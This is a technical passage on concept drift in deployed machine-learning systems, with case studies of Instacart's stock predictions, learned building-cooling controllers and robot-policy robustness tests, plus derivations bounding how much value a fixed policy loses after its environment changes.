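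Machine-written posts can change the crowd's language too. In *Language models and language change*, Trott names three conditions for a lasting influence: how widely people use language models in a given setting, how measurably machine text differs from human text, and how far users pick up the models' wording. Machine text can affect a classifier even before users pick up that wording, because it changes the mix of inputs as soon as people post it. If a model then trains on posts that it or a related model wrote, the drift is partly induced, as with a recommender that learns from its own selections. Where machine text looks just like human text, nobody can measure its share from the text alone.

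### The spring of 2020

In early 2020 many crowds changed at once. Justen and colleagues cite a study in which outdated classifiers of opinions about vaccines suddenly lost about 20 per cent of their performance. The grocery delivery service Instacart had a similar problem, though its labels were much more objective. Customers order through an app, and shoppers collect the goods in ordinary stores and mark each item as found or not found. A model uses these records to predict which items will be in stock.

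From mid-March 2020, customers stockpiled toilet paper, hand sanitizer, eggs and other goods. The metric Instacart used to check its item-availability model fell from 93 to 61 per cent (Vanian, 2020, *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*). The change in customers' behaviour had caused concept drift, because the same item in the same store now had a much lower chance of being on the shelf.

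Instacart's engineers trained the model on a shorter period of data. Vanian says they cut it from several weeks to at most ten days, while Instacart's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic* says they cut it from 30 days to a week or even three days. They also retuned the model's settings and began updating its predictions every hour, up from every three hours according to Vanian. By June the metric was back to about 85 per cent.

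A shorter period helps because less of its data predates a recent change. One week after a sudden change, 77 per cent of the data in a 30-day window is still from before it, compared with 30 per cent in a ten-day window. The drawback is that the shorter window has only a third of the data, so the random error in an estimated stock level is about 1.7 times as large (√3). Discounting old data didn't help Koren's film recommender, but Instacart was predicting stock on shelves that could empty overnight, and it had a constant supply of new observations.

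It is uncertain how much of the recovery came from the repair, because no group of stores kept the old model for comparison. Instacart also reports that in early March the share of ordered items found by shoppers fell by nearly 30 per cent, close to the fall in the metric. If the metric partly measured how full the shelves were, it would have risen as stores restocked, even without a better model.

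Retraining also takes time, because the model needs enough new observations to learn from. In a later account, Instacart describes a faster adjustment that doesn't change the model. The app offers an item only if its predicted chance of being in stock exceeds a threshold, and staff can change that threshold by retailer, location or type of product. If the model still gives flour an 80 per cent chance when shoppers find it only half the time, staff can remove it from the app immediately by raising its threshold from 70 to 85 per cent. However, customers can then no longer order flour from stores that do have it.

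## What changes in a building, and how do learned controllers cope?

Much of the drift in a building is physical. Heat exchangers clog, sensors lose their calibration and the seasons change. People matter mainly because they give off heat and want to be comfortable. A learned controller needs recent data to adapt to these changes, but one building produces only one stream of data, and a failed experiment leaves rooms too hot or too cold.

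### What a controller decides

Many large buildings use chilled water for cooling. Chillers, which work like big refrigerators, cool the water, and pumps send it to coils that cool the air for the rooms. A separate loop of water carries heat from the chillers to cooling towers outside. The controller sets target values, or *setpoints*, such as the temperature of the chilled water, and decides how many chillers and pumps to run. These choices affect each other. For example, running the cooling towers harder uses more power but sends colder water to the chillers, which then use less.

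Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, describe the control of heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) as a stack of layers. At the bottom, feedback loops hold each temperature or pressure near its setpoint. Most use PID control, which adjusts a valve or motor according to the current gap between measurement and setpoint, the gap accumulated so far, and how fast the gap is changing. A supervisory layer chooses the setpoints, usually in one of three ways:

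- *Rule-based control* follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. It stays the same until someone rewrites them.
- *Model predictive control* (MPC) uses a model of the building to plan the coming hours at the lowest cost. It carries out only the first step of the plan and then plans again from new measurements.
- *Reinforcement learning* trains a policy on the building's own data or in a simulation.

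Replanning helps MPC recover from surprises, but it doesn't correct a model that has become wrong, so some MPC systems refit their model during operation. Some reinforcement learners also learn a model and plan with it. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the boundary between the two methods is blurry.

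### What drifts, and how fast

| What changes | Pace | Effect on the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Hours to seasons | The plant needs different settings, and may switch to a different operating mode |
| Occupancy | Hours | The same rooms need more or less cooling |
| Heat exchangers | Months to years as scale and dirt build up, then a jump when someone cleans them | The same settings use more energy, or suddenly less |
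| Sensors | Slow loss of calibration, then a jump at recalibration | The readings change but the building does not |
| Control software | At each update | The same command produces a different action |

Weather is the easiest of these to deal with, because the controller can measure it. A cold day is then just another state, and a policy that has learned what to do in that state needs no update. The same would be true of occupancy if the controller could measure it, but the campus building that Naug and colleagues studied had no occupancy sensors. When a crowd arrives for an event, such a building needs more cooling even though none of the controller's inputs has changed. In the controller's data, this appears as a change in the transition probabilities. Adding sensors can therefore reduce some kinds of drift to changes in state, which a policy can learn to handle.

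Changes to the software that carries out commands are easy to overlook. During the live trials by Luo and colleagues, engineers improved this software several times, and each improvement could make earlier data about a command's effects slightly wrong.

### The trials at two cooling plants

Luo and colleagues tried their controller, called BCOOLER, at a university and at a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. They had no accurate simulator, so it had to learn from the plants themselves. Every five minutes it chose its settings in four steps:

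1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that respected 59 fixed limits.
2. For each combination, an ensemble of ten neural networks predicted the average power use over the next 15 minutes. The networks also predicted 24 measurements that had to stay within limits, such as water temperatures.
3. It discarded combinations that were likely to break a limit, and kept a larger safety margin where the ten networks disagreed.
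4. It chose among the remaining combinations by their predicted power use and the networks' disagreement about it.

The ten networks had the same design but started from different random weights and received the data in different orders. Their predictions tend to be similar in familiar situations and differ in unfamiliar ones. BCOOLER used the mean (μ) and standard deviation (σ) of their power predictions to choose each action. In 95 per cent of steps, it chose the action with the lowest μ + σ. In the other 5 per cent it explored, picking an action at random but favouring those with low μ − σ.

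Suppose the networks predict 500 kW for one combination, with a standard deviation of 5, and 490 kW for another, with a standard deviation of 20. The cautious score adds the standard deviation, giving 505 and 510, so BCOOLER would normally choose the first combination. The exploratory score subtracts it, giving 495 and 470, so when exploring, BCOOLER would choose the second, which might turn out to be better. It made a decision every five minutes and explored about 14 times a day.

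BCOOLER retrained its networks every day on all the data collected so far. It had little data to learn from, because a plant that records a sample every five minutes produces only about 300 a day. The facility managers expected BCOOLER to match the existing rules within a few weeks.

A hand-written rule, rather than the learned networks, decided how many chillers to run, because a chiller was not allowed to switch on and off more than once in two hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The old controller took over automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by too much or found no permissible action, and staff could switch back to it at any time.

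To measure the savings, Luo and colleagues ran BCOOLER and the old rules on alternate days at each plant for three months, so both faced similar weather and each ran on every day of the week once a fortnight. They dropped the first two hours after each handover, when the plant still reflected the previous controller's decisions, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other, while keeping to the comfort limits about as well as the old rules.

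Luo and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these savings. They had tuned the old rules before the trials, so the savings might be larger at an ordinary plant. At one site the savings grew during the trial, but this is weak evidence that the controller was improving. More training data may have helped, but so may software fixes and the arrival of autumn. BCOOLER saved more in cool weather and at low load, because the controller has few choices when equipment runs near its maximum.

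### What happens when someone recalibrates a sensor

BCOOLER learned to exploit poorly calibrated sensors. At times the sensor inside a chiller read 2°F (1.1°C) higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, although both measured nearly the same water. The water in the main pipe was supposed to stay at or below 45°F. A chiller set to 45°F would produce a main-pipe reading of 43°F and waste energy. BCOOLER instead set the chiller to 47°F, which gave exactly 45°F in the main pipe.

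The same correction can become a mistake as soon as the sensors agree again. A setting of 47°F would then produce water at 47°F, which is over the limit. The networks might detect the new relationship from the current readings, but otherwise they would need new data. If every day's data counts equally and someone recalibrates the sensors after 60 days, then a week later only about a tenth of the training data comes from after the recalibration. Daily retraining adds new data quickly, but it doesn't remove the influence of the old data.

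Drift also prevented Luo and colleagues from finding out which parts of their system mattered. Researchers usually do this with an ablation, in which they remove one component and measure how much worse the system gets. Luo and colleagues would have had to run two versions side by side for long enough to cover a range of weather and loads, while the plant itself kept changing. They list eight techniques for dealing with the difficulties of the trials. Testing each for three months would take two years at a single plant, so they report no ablations, and the trials can't show how much of the 9 and 13 per cent savings came from daily retraining.

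### Models that ignore the controls

Before the trials, Luo and colleagues had less than a year of data from each plant under its old rules. The predictions of models trained on this data often didn't depend on the controller's actions at all. The old rules always did the same thing in the same situation and kept many settings constant. A model could therefore achieve low test error by predicting energy use from the weather and the load alone, even though it couldn't predict the effect of a different setting.

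Prediction error didn't reveal the problem, so the team wrote tests based on what engineers knew about the plant. For example, at a cooling load of 200 tons (about 700 kW), running two chillers takes more power than running one, while at 800 tons it takes less. Each test changes only the number of chillers in the model's input and checks whether the predicted power rises or falls as expected. The team used the average result over many tests as the main criterion for deploying a new model.

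Two changes helped the models pass. The team reduced the inputs from 176 measurements to 50, which left fewer variables besides the actions from which a model could predict the outcome. They also trained only on data from BCOOLER's own operation because it covered many more combinations of settings, although they had about ten times as much data from the old rules. Choosing inputs this way increased some models' prediction errors, but the team accepted that in return for models that better captured the effects of actions.

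Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, had a related problem with a hotel air-conditioning controller that was to set the valves letting chilled water into each cooling unit. They first built a simulator that looked up the seven most similar moments in the building's records. In those records, valves are often open when rooms are hot, because the existing controller opens them to cool the room. In some units the simulator reproduced this correlation instead of the cooling effect. In 26 of 45 units it also predicted that energy use would fall when the valve opened, although the two rose together in the raw data. Ali and colleagues corrected this by adding physical rules, but later abandoned the simulator.

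A recommender's logs similarly lack data on items it never showed. A building controller can collect its missing data by trying other settings, but someone has to permit it to experiment in an occupied building.

### What it can cost to freeze a controller

Naug and colleagues made the comparison that the cooling-plant trials lacked, though only in simulation. They trained neural networks on 20 months of records from a three-storey university building with offices, classrooms, a gymnasium and a small cafeteria. The networks predicted heating energy, cooling energy and whether the heating valve was open, and the controller learned in the building they simulated. Every half hour it could raise or lower the temperature of the air leaving the central unit by up to 2°F. Half of its reward came from saving energy compared with the building's existing rules, and half from keeping the air near the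 occupants' preferred temperature.

One controller stayed fixed after its initial training, while the other relearned every week. Naug and colleagues first moved the three-month window of training data forward by a week and updated the simulated building, then continued training the controller in it. They retrained only the later layers of the energy models, which saved time with almost no loss of accuracy. Because all this happens offline, engineers can check a new controller before installing it.

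The next table gives the average weekly results over 31 weeks, compared with the existing rules. A kBTU is about 0.29 kilowatt-hours.

| Energy | Relearned every week | Never updated |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | 189 kBTU saved (12.6%) | 191 kBTU saved (12.8%) |
| Heating | 112 kBTU saved (7.2%) | 161 kBTU more used (54.9%) |
| Total | 301 kBTU saved | 30 kBTU saved |

Freezing the controller did not harm cooling but eliminated nine-tenths of the total savings. The 54.9 per cent is harder to interpret, because the two heating percentages imply different baselines. If 161 kBTU is 54.9 per cent of the usual heating energy, the building used about 290 kBTU a week, but if 112 kBTU is 7.2 per cent, it used about 1,560. The percentages are probably averages of weekly percentages, in which a mild week with hardly any heating counts as much as a cold one, so the absolute amounts are a better guide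 to the loss.

Most of the trouble began on 12 October, when the weather turned cold and the central unit switched from the heating coil it uses in warm, humid weather to one that warms incoming cold air. The fixed controller had last trained in warmer weather and kept sending out cool air, so the heaters in individual parts of the building had to make up the difference. The relearned controller also did badly at first and improved only after training on data from the week of the switch.

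This switch happens whenever the outside air is cold and dry enough, so it is recurring drift, and a full year of training data would include it. Some of the loss may therefore come from the short training window rather than from freezing the controller's parameters. The short window may also be a problem for the relearned controller, because three months of data ending in October contain little or no winter weather. Relearning starts from the controller's earlier parameters, which may preserve some of what it learned the previous winter. If they don't, the controller has to learn about the cold again every autumn, unless engineers add older or simulated cold-weather data to its training.

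Naug and colleagues propose relearning when the reward keeps falling, but in this experiment they relearned weekly whether or not anything had changed. Either way, the controller performs poorly until it has enough new data. This is tolerable if conditions change every few months, but not if they change every few days.

### One house, two controllers

Mulayim and colleagues tested MPC and reinforcement learning in an occupied house in Indiana, each for about a month. The house dates from the 1920s and has a heat pump with electric backup heaters, which are much less efficient. Every hour, the controller sent a new setpoint to the thermostat. Both methods used the same simple model of the house:

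C dT/dt = (T_m − T)/R_m + (T_out − T)/R_out + Q_heating + Q_other

T is the indoor temperature, T_out the outdoor temperature and T_m the temperature of the heavy parts of the building. R_m is the resistance to heat flow between the indoor air and the heavy parts, and R_out is the resistance between the indoor air and the outdoors, so a large R_out means good insulation. C is the heat needed to warm the house by one degree. Q_heating is the heat from the heat pump and backup heaters, and Q_other is the heat from the sun, people and appliances.

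The main difference was that the learner kept updating after deployment, whereas engineers fitted the MPC model once and did not change it. The learner first imitated the existing thermostat control from old records so that it would behave reasonably from the start. It then updated its model and its trade-off between comfort and energy every midnight, using that day's data.

The savings in the next table are relative to ordinary thermostat control, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. The share of dissatisfied people is an estimate from a standard comfort formula, and engineers usually accept up to 10 per cent.

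| Measure | MPC | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Energy saved, adjusted for outdoor temperature | 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9) | 20.9% (2.6 to 38.4) |
| Energy saved, adjusted for the indoor–outdoor difference | 11.3% (7.3 to 15.2) | 8.0% (4.1 to 11.9) |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.1°C | 18.3°C |
| Estimated share of dissatisfied people | 9.9% | 13.5% |

In the top row the learner appears to save slightly more, but the intervals overlap almost completely. The learner also lowered the average indoor temperature by 1.6 degrees from the 19.9°C under ordinary control, while MPC lowered it by 0.8. The second row counts only savings from running the equipment more efficiently, not from keeping the house cooler. On this measure, the learner's savings fall by more than half and MPC saves slightly more, although this difference isn't statistically significant either.

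The people in the house reported discomfort three times while the learning controller was in charge. The first report came on the second day, when the controller let the house get cold. It quickly gave comfort more weight after that. The other two came about three weeks into the trial, when the house was at 18°C, the temperature they had asked for at that time of day. A controller can't correct that kind of error by tracking its target more closely, because the target is wrong.

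Drift could also have distorted the comparison. Mulayim and colleagues tested MPC and ordinary control in the winter of 2022–23 and the learner in early 2025, with no days of ordinary control in that later winter. They adjusted for temperature, but any other change over those two years, such as wear in the heat pump or new habits in the household, would make the learner look better or worse. They also had only 23 usable days for each method.

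The way each controller weighed comfort may matter more than its algorithm. The learner's reward used a fixed penalty for each degree-hour of discomfort, while the MPC system recalculated its penalty every 12 hours to keep predicted dissatisfaction below 10 per cent. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, separated the effect of the algorithm from that of the comfort rule in a simulated house in Brussels. At the highest discomfort penalty in their main comparison, MPC and two reinforcement learning methods differed by at most 2 per cent in energy use. Replacing the penalty with strict comfort limits changed energy use by 7 to 33 per cent.

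This simulation provides little evidence about the benefits of adapting, because the weather forecasts were perfect and the house didn't age. Liebeskind and colleagues review earlier comparisons, which had mixed results. In one simulated year, reinforcement learning saved 7.1 per cent and several versions of MPC saved between 7.2 and 8.4 per cent. In another study, with realistic forecast errors, reinforcement learning did better than a linear form of MPC. They conclude that MPC's advantage depends on accurate models and predictions. If so, a controller that keeps learning should gradually gain an advantage as conditions drift, but a one-month trial is too short to show this.

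### What the learner in the house learned

The nightly updates did not clearly improve the learner's model. Most parameters were still changing when the trial ended. The estimate of the area through which sunlight warms the house became negative, which would mean that sunshine cools the house. The learner's initial value for R_out was about half the MPC model's value, and it moved further from that value over the month.

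Mulayim and colleagues suggest two reasons. The learner never explored, so its data contained little variety, like the data from the old rules at the cooling plants. It also planned how much power to use but could only send a temperature to the thermostat. The thermostat had its own sensor in a different part of the house and often stopped the heating earlier than planned. The learner's records therefore linked planned actions to the results of different actions.

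The learner still saved energy, probably because the equation above limits how wrong the model can be. Whatever its parameters, the model predicts that more heating makes the house warmer and cold weather makes it cooler. A general neural network is not guaranteed to predict this unless its designers build in the constraint.

Failures of the internet connection and the measuring system interrupted the learner five times, for a total of about seven days. Such interruptions are worse for a controller that learns, because it may record a command that never reached the thermostat as carried out and train on a false example of its effect. MPC would lose control for an hour, but its model would stay the same. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat before using the data. They also mention a comparison in a commercial test building, where controllers often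 failed because of communication errors rather than their algorithms.

They estimate that installing the system in another house would take six working days with the learner and nine with MPC. Even one day of an engineer's time can cost more than $1,000, which is several years' savings for a typical home. Adaptation would therefore be most valuable if it reduced this work. In the trial it removed some of the initial tuning but added repairs, each taking half a day to two days.

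### Learning every five minutes

Ali and colleagues update their model far more often, and it learns the fastest, but it only makes forecasts. It predicts the temperature that each cooling unit in a hotel will measure five minutes later. When the measurement arrives, the model takes one training step on its error and then makes the next forecast, with no separate retraining.

A model like this can also learn from every faulty measurement. Ali and colleagues therefore put five gates between a reading and the model's parameters:

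1. The missing-reading gate fills gaps from a memory of what the same sensor usually reads at that time of day. Each new reading gets half the weight, so yesterday's counts for a half, the previous day's for a quarter, and so on. Filled-in values never enter the memory.
2. The range gate limits temperatures to what is physically possible and other measurements to a set distance from their average.
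3. The tensor gate replaces infinite or undefined numbers with zero before they reach the network.
4. The learning gate skips an update if the error or the gradient (the direction and size of the correction) is not a finite number. It also scales down very large gradients.
5. The lifecycle gate prevents two updates from running at once and saves the model in a way that never leaves a half-written file. It also stops the program from starting if the saved model doesn't fit the software. Otherwise a new, untrained model could replace the old one while the system appeared to be working normally.

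Together, the gates limit how much a single bad reading can change the model, however large the error. Ali and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded data. After three sudden spikes of 3.3 to 5.1°C, the forecasts returned to normal within one, five and nine steps, or at most 45 minutes. However, the gates can't detect a sensor that slowly loses its calibration, because its readings are all plausible, and the model will learn to predict them.

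Ali and colleagues replayed 18 months of data from one hotel, from September 2024 to March 2026. The average error was 0.38°C for the large air-handling units, 0.45°C for the units that bring in fresh air and 0.16°C for the small units in individual rooms. These figures include the start, when the model had learned nothing, and every change of season. Errors did not trend upward in the last 25 days. This shows that constant updating can stay stable for a long time, but not that it was necessary. They report no comparison with a frozen forecaster, or with the simple forecast that the temperature in five minutes will be the same as now.

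### A controller that only gives advice

The hotel's valve controller learns more slowly and under tighter restrictions. Its second version trains every night at 2 a.m. on recorded measurements and valve positions. A penalty keeps its choices close to those of the policy already installed. The system scores the new policy on data not used in training and can restore the old one by copying a file. Fixed rules that training can't change limit the policy's commands to the valves. For example, each change is limited to 10 percentage points per five minutes.

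So far, both versions have run only in *shadow mode*, in which the system runs a policy on live data and logs its choices without carrying them out. A frozen policy from the first version has run this way on 104 units since 19 September 2026. Shadow mode protects guests from bad decisions and has already exposed differences between the training data and the real hotel. In the training records, the fans in the room units were always on, but in live operation they were off 23 per cent of the time. The trial couldn't yet measure the effect on energy use because the energy meter was waiting for repair.

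In shadow mode, the existing controller still sets the valves, so the measurements can't show whether the learned policy is better. The nightly learner also trains on these measurements, which never include the results of its own policy's actions. When Ali and colleagues replayed 60 days of data through an earlier specification of the learner, its policy moved 49 to 90 percentage points away from the existing controller's valve positions. The penalty prevents such jumps, but it also makes it harder to discover a much better policy. Ali and colleagues conclude that only a trial in which the learned controller moves the valves can show an improvement.

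### How long a trial has to last

Few learned controllers have run in real buildings for long. The trials at the two cooling plants each lasted three months and took place between seasons. Mulayim and colleagues found only four earlier field experiments with reinforcement learning in homes, which lasted three, five, five and thirty days. The 18-month hotel result comes from replaying a forecaster, and the 31-week result for the university building comes from a simulation. No learned controller in these field trials ran for a full year, although heat exchangers take months or years to clog.

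Short trials can detect large savings but not small differences. Ali and colleagues calculated how long it would take to measure savings at a second hotel by comparing its energy use with a statistical estimate of what the old controller would have used. Measuring a 10 per cent saving to within half its size, with only 68 per cent confidence, would take about four weeks, and a 5 per cent saving would take about four months. An adaptive controller and a frozen copy may differ by even less, so the building could change before a comparison between them was finished.

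The statistical estimate can drift too. Its total error was only 0.07 per cent over one 46-day test period. But in December 2025 the hotel used 26 per cent more energy than a year earlier for the same peak heat and humidity, and the estimate was off by almost 8 per cent over a 43-day period used to check the model. An error of that size could hide most of a 10 per cent saving or produce a false one. Retraining on a longer history reduced the total error in a later period from 6.05 to 1.38 per cent. However, the estimate can be trained only on days when the old system is in control, and there are no more such days once a learned controller runs all the time.

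Alternating the old and new controllers by day, as at the cooling plants, avoids this problem because the old controller keeps producing new data for comparison. Ali and colleagues plan to do the same when their controller takes over the valves. However, alternating loses about half of any savings during the trial and halves the number of days on which the learner can collect data about the effects of its own actions.

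## Why can a small change cost a fixed policy so much?

The classifier trained on political tweets from 2015 lost 43 points by 2020, but political language had changed a great deal in those five years. If the data change only slightly, a predictor's average accuracy can fall only slightly. A policy's performance can fall much further after a small change, because its actions help determine which situations it faces next, so one changed outcome can affect everything that follows.

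### From one error to a chain of errors

*Total variation* measures how much probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, regardless of how far it moves. Suppose a program forecasts rain, with a loss of 0 for a correct forecast and 1 for a wrong one. If the joint distribution of measurements and weather moves by 1 per cent in total variation, the average loss can rise by at most 0.01. It rises by that much if the program was right in all the cases that moved and is now wrong in all of them. The other 99 per cent of cases don't change, because the weather doesn't depend on earlier forecasts.

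For a policy, the quantity to compare is the *value* V(s), the discounted sum of rewards it can expect from state s onwards. If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.98, the greatest possible value is 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50. Now let every transition distribution move by at most ε in total variation, while the policy and the reward function stay the same. A limit on the loss follows from the fact that a state's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

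V_old(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P_old(s′|s) V_old(s′)

V_new(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P_new(s′|s) V_new(s′)

Subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives

V_old(s) − V_new(s) = γ Σ [P_old(s′|s) − P_new(s′|s)] V_old(s′) + γ Σ P_new(s′|s) [V_old(s′) − V_new(s′)]

The first sum is the cost of landing in different states at the next step. At most ε of the probability moves, and two states can differ in value by at most 1/(1 − γ), so this cost is at most γε/(1 − γ). The second sum is the loss from the next state onwards. If Δ is the largest loss for any state, the second sum is at most γΔ. Therefore

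Δ ≤ γε/(1 − γ) + γΔ

Δ ≤ γε/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.98 and ε = 0.01, the change in a single step lowers the policy's value by at most 0.49. Over all future steps, the limit is 50 times as high, at 24.5, which is almost half of the greatest possible value.

This is a version of the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 to bound the error from evaluating a policy in an imperfect model of its environment. *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) proves it in much the same way for a fixed policy moved from one environment to another.

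### How much a policy can really lose

The figure of 24.5 is a worst case, and no policy can actually lose that much. For an exact case, suppose a controller earns a reward of 1 at every step for keeping a pump running, which gives it a value of 50. After a change, each step carries a 1 per cent chance of a fault that ends all reward. The pump survives each step with probability 0.99, so

V_new = 1 + (0.98 × 0.99) + (0.98 × 0.99)² + … = 1/(1 − 0.98 × 0.99) ≈ 33.6

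The controller loses 16.4, about a third of its value. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove that no change of this size can cause a larger loss. The standard bound is higher because it adds another 1 per cent of misplaced probability at every step, which comes to 100 per cent after 100 steps. But a pump that has failed can't fail again, so 37 per cent of such pumps would still be running after 100 steps (0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37).

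The next table applies both formulas to a 1 per cent change at different discount factors.

| γ | Greatest possible value | Standard bound on the loss | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 (8%) |
| 0.98 | 50 | 24.5 | 16.4 (33%) |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 (50%) |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 (91%) |

At γ = 0.999 the standard bound is ten times the greatest possible value, so it doesn't constrain the loss. But the exact loss also rises steeply as γ increases, because a policy whose value depends more on distant rewards loses more from a small risk that recurs at every step.

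Most real changes do less damage than this, often because the system can recover. If the pump has a 10 per cent chance of restarting at each step, a fault lasts ten steps on average and the value falls only to 46.2. The loss also depends on where the change occurs. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) expresses the loss as a sum of one-step errors, each weighted by how often the policy visits the state where the error occurs. If the transitions change only in states where the policy spends a tenth of its discounted time, the standard bound drops from 24.5 to 2.45. However, that share of time must be measured after the change, and drift can lead a policy into states it used to avoid.

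A fall in a policy's value is also different from the loss due to keeping that policy fixed. If the controller can do nothing to prevent the fault, a newly trained policy would also earn 33.6, and retraining would be pointless. In other cases the old policy gets worse while a different policy would do better than before. Lobel and Parr show that the best policy before a change can fall short of the best one after it by at most twice the largest possible fall in value, or about 33 in this example. The loss due to keeping a policy fixed can therefore be anything from zero to about two-thirds of the greatest possible value.

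### Outdated estimates and narrow logs

Many reinforcement learners choose actions by estimating the total future reward of each. These estimates depend on what used to happen after the action, so they can be wrong after a change even if the current state looks familiar.

Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems*, simulate a proxy, a program that distributes requests among several servers. One job in ten takes ten times as long as it should and delays those queued behind it. If an answer is late, the proxy can send a duplicate request to another server and use whichever answer arrives first. The duplicates use idle capacity in light traffic, but in heavy traffic they lengthen the queues, which can make more answers late and trigger more duplicates. An agent that learned in light traffic would overrate the benefit of sending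 duplicates early, and freezing it would preserve the mistake. When the researchers switched between traffic patterns, a pretrained agent performed poorly on one that was very different from those in its training.

A policy that learned only from logs may have no useful estimates for a new situation. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, note that experiments on a live system nearly always have consequences, so operators avoid bold ones and the logs cover few situations and few actions. Violations of safety limits are especially rare. At the chiller plants, models trained on such narrow logs ignored the effects of their own actions. If the old controller always avoided some state, the policy may have had no examples of how to recover from it.

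Choosing the action with the highest estimate makes this worse, because an estimate may be high only by mistake. Suppose ten untried actions are each worth 10, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 13 on average. An agent that is still learning would try that action, get 10 and correct its estimate, whereas a frozen policy would repeat the choice every time the situation recurs.

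*Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) tested simulated robots whose policies were trained on fixed data. After a mild change in how the joints move, policies trained with two existing methods lost more than half their score, while those trained with the paper's method lost 19.3 per cent. After a mild change in body shape, the existing methods lost 62 and 79 per cent and the paper's method lost 42 per cent. Better training on fixed data therefore helps a good deal, but a 42 per cent loss is still large for a change at the easiest level.

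### When the reward still looks normal

Operators who watch only a policy's reward may not notice that it is failing. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated robot arms on opening a drawer under changed conditions. Two policies both scored 99.6 per cent for performance, but one kept the strain on the arm's joints within the permitted limit in 84 per cent of attempts and the other in none. An operator who saw only the score would rate the two policies equally, although the second would probably wear out or damage a real arm.

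Drift can even raise the measured reward. If the water temperature sensor at a cooling plant gradually starts to read too low, a controller rewarded for saving energy will let the water get warmer than it should. Energy use falls and the measured reward rises, but the rooms get warmer. Continued learning would not fix this, because the learner would use the same faulty sensor. Behdin and colleagues, who argue that deployed agents should keep learning, acknowledge that a degraded sensor can corrupt the learning signal and limit their argument to systems with trustworthy feedback.

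### A pendulum that rusts

Behdin and colleagues isolated the effect of freezing in a small simulation called Rusting Pendulum. A rod hangs from a hinge, and the agent has to swing it upright and keep it there by applying one of seven levels of torque (turning force). It observes the rod's position and speed. The reward at each step is

r = −(θ² + 0.1 θ̇² + 0.001 A²)

where θ is the angle from upright, θ̇ the speed of rotation and A the torque. The best possible reward is 0, for a rod that stands still and upright without any torque. Friction in the hinge slows the rod by an amount b × θ̇ per unit of time, and b grows faster and faster during the run, as if the hinge were rusting. When b doubles, the agent needs twice as much torque to overcome friction at a given speed. It can't observe b directly.

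Behdin and colleagues trained one agent continuously for 250,000 steps. Every 30,000 steps, they saved a copy of its policy and ran the copy without further updates. On a pendulum without rust, the later copies did as well as the agent that kept learning. On the rusting pendulum, the copies got worse as friction grew, because they had never learned the larger torques that the stiffer hinge required, while the learning agent stayed close to its best performance. The pattern appeared across 30 independent runs, although the failures varied so much that the team considered confidence intervals misleading and plotted every run instead.

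The comparison between the two pendulums shows convincingly that the frozen copies failed because of the rust, not because freezing is harmful in itself. But rust that keeps accumulating favours an agent that keeps learning. Behdin and colleagues mention that tuning the learning rate might reduce the gap. They compared the learner only with policies trained at the friction levels met so far, not with a fixed policy trained on many friction levels from the start.

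### Tests on simulated robots

In 2020, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested frozen policies on a wider range of changes. They trained a leading algorithm of the time on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking with two legs, four legs or a humanoid body. They then changed one physical property at a time, such as the length of the pole, the stiffness of the joints or the friction of the ground. In many cases the trained policy failed completely. The team chose some of the changes to find out where policies break, so the results don't show how often failures would occur in practice.

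In a much larger test of current methods, Chen and colleagues trained 20 algorithms on tasks that included walking, handling objects, navigation and driving, then froze the resulting policies and tested them under 220 different changes. Fourteen of the algorithms were designed to withstand change and six were standard. Both groups got steadily worse as the changes became stronger.

How much harm a change did depended on the task. Chen and colleagues took their strongest method that learns by interaction and their strongest that learns from fixed data, and tested both on a one-legged hopping robot and an arm that pushes objects. Changes in the physics did the most harm on both tasks. Delays lowered the hopping robot's score by about two-thirds, because a robot that corrects its balance too late falls over. Moving the target lowered the arm's score by about a quarter. When several changes occurred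 together, both policies fell below half of their normal score.

The measured size of a change can be a poor guide to how much it harms performance. Chen and colleagues also tested a robot policy, built on a large pretrained model, that turns camera images and instructions into movements, on the task of inserting a battery into a computer mouse. The policy kept 95 per cent of its performance under the strongest change in gravity. By their measure, the strongest blurring altered the images by only 13 per cent, but performance fell to a third of normal. A change in brightness altered the same images seven times as much and barely reduced performance. An alarm based only on how much the images changed would have missed the blur and gone off for the harmless change in brightness.

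### Training a fixed policy for many conditions

All these losses depend on what the policy met in training. Someone who expects a hinge to rust can train on rusty hinges, and a fixed policy may then need no updates. *Domain randomization* does this by drawing new physical properties, such as friction or mass, for each training episode. The policy learns to maximize its average result over all of them:

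max over π of the average of J(π; p)

J(π; p) is the total reward of policy π in an environment with dynamics p. A *robust objective* instead maximizes the result under the worst dynamics in a chosen set 𝒫:

max over π of min over p in 𝒫 of J(π; p)

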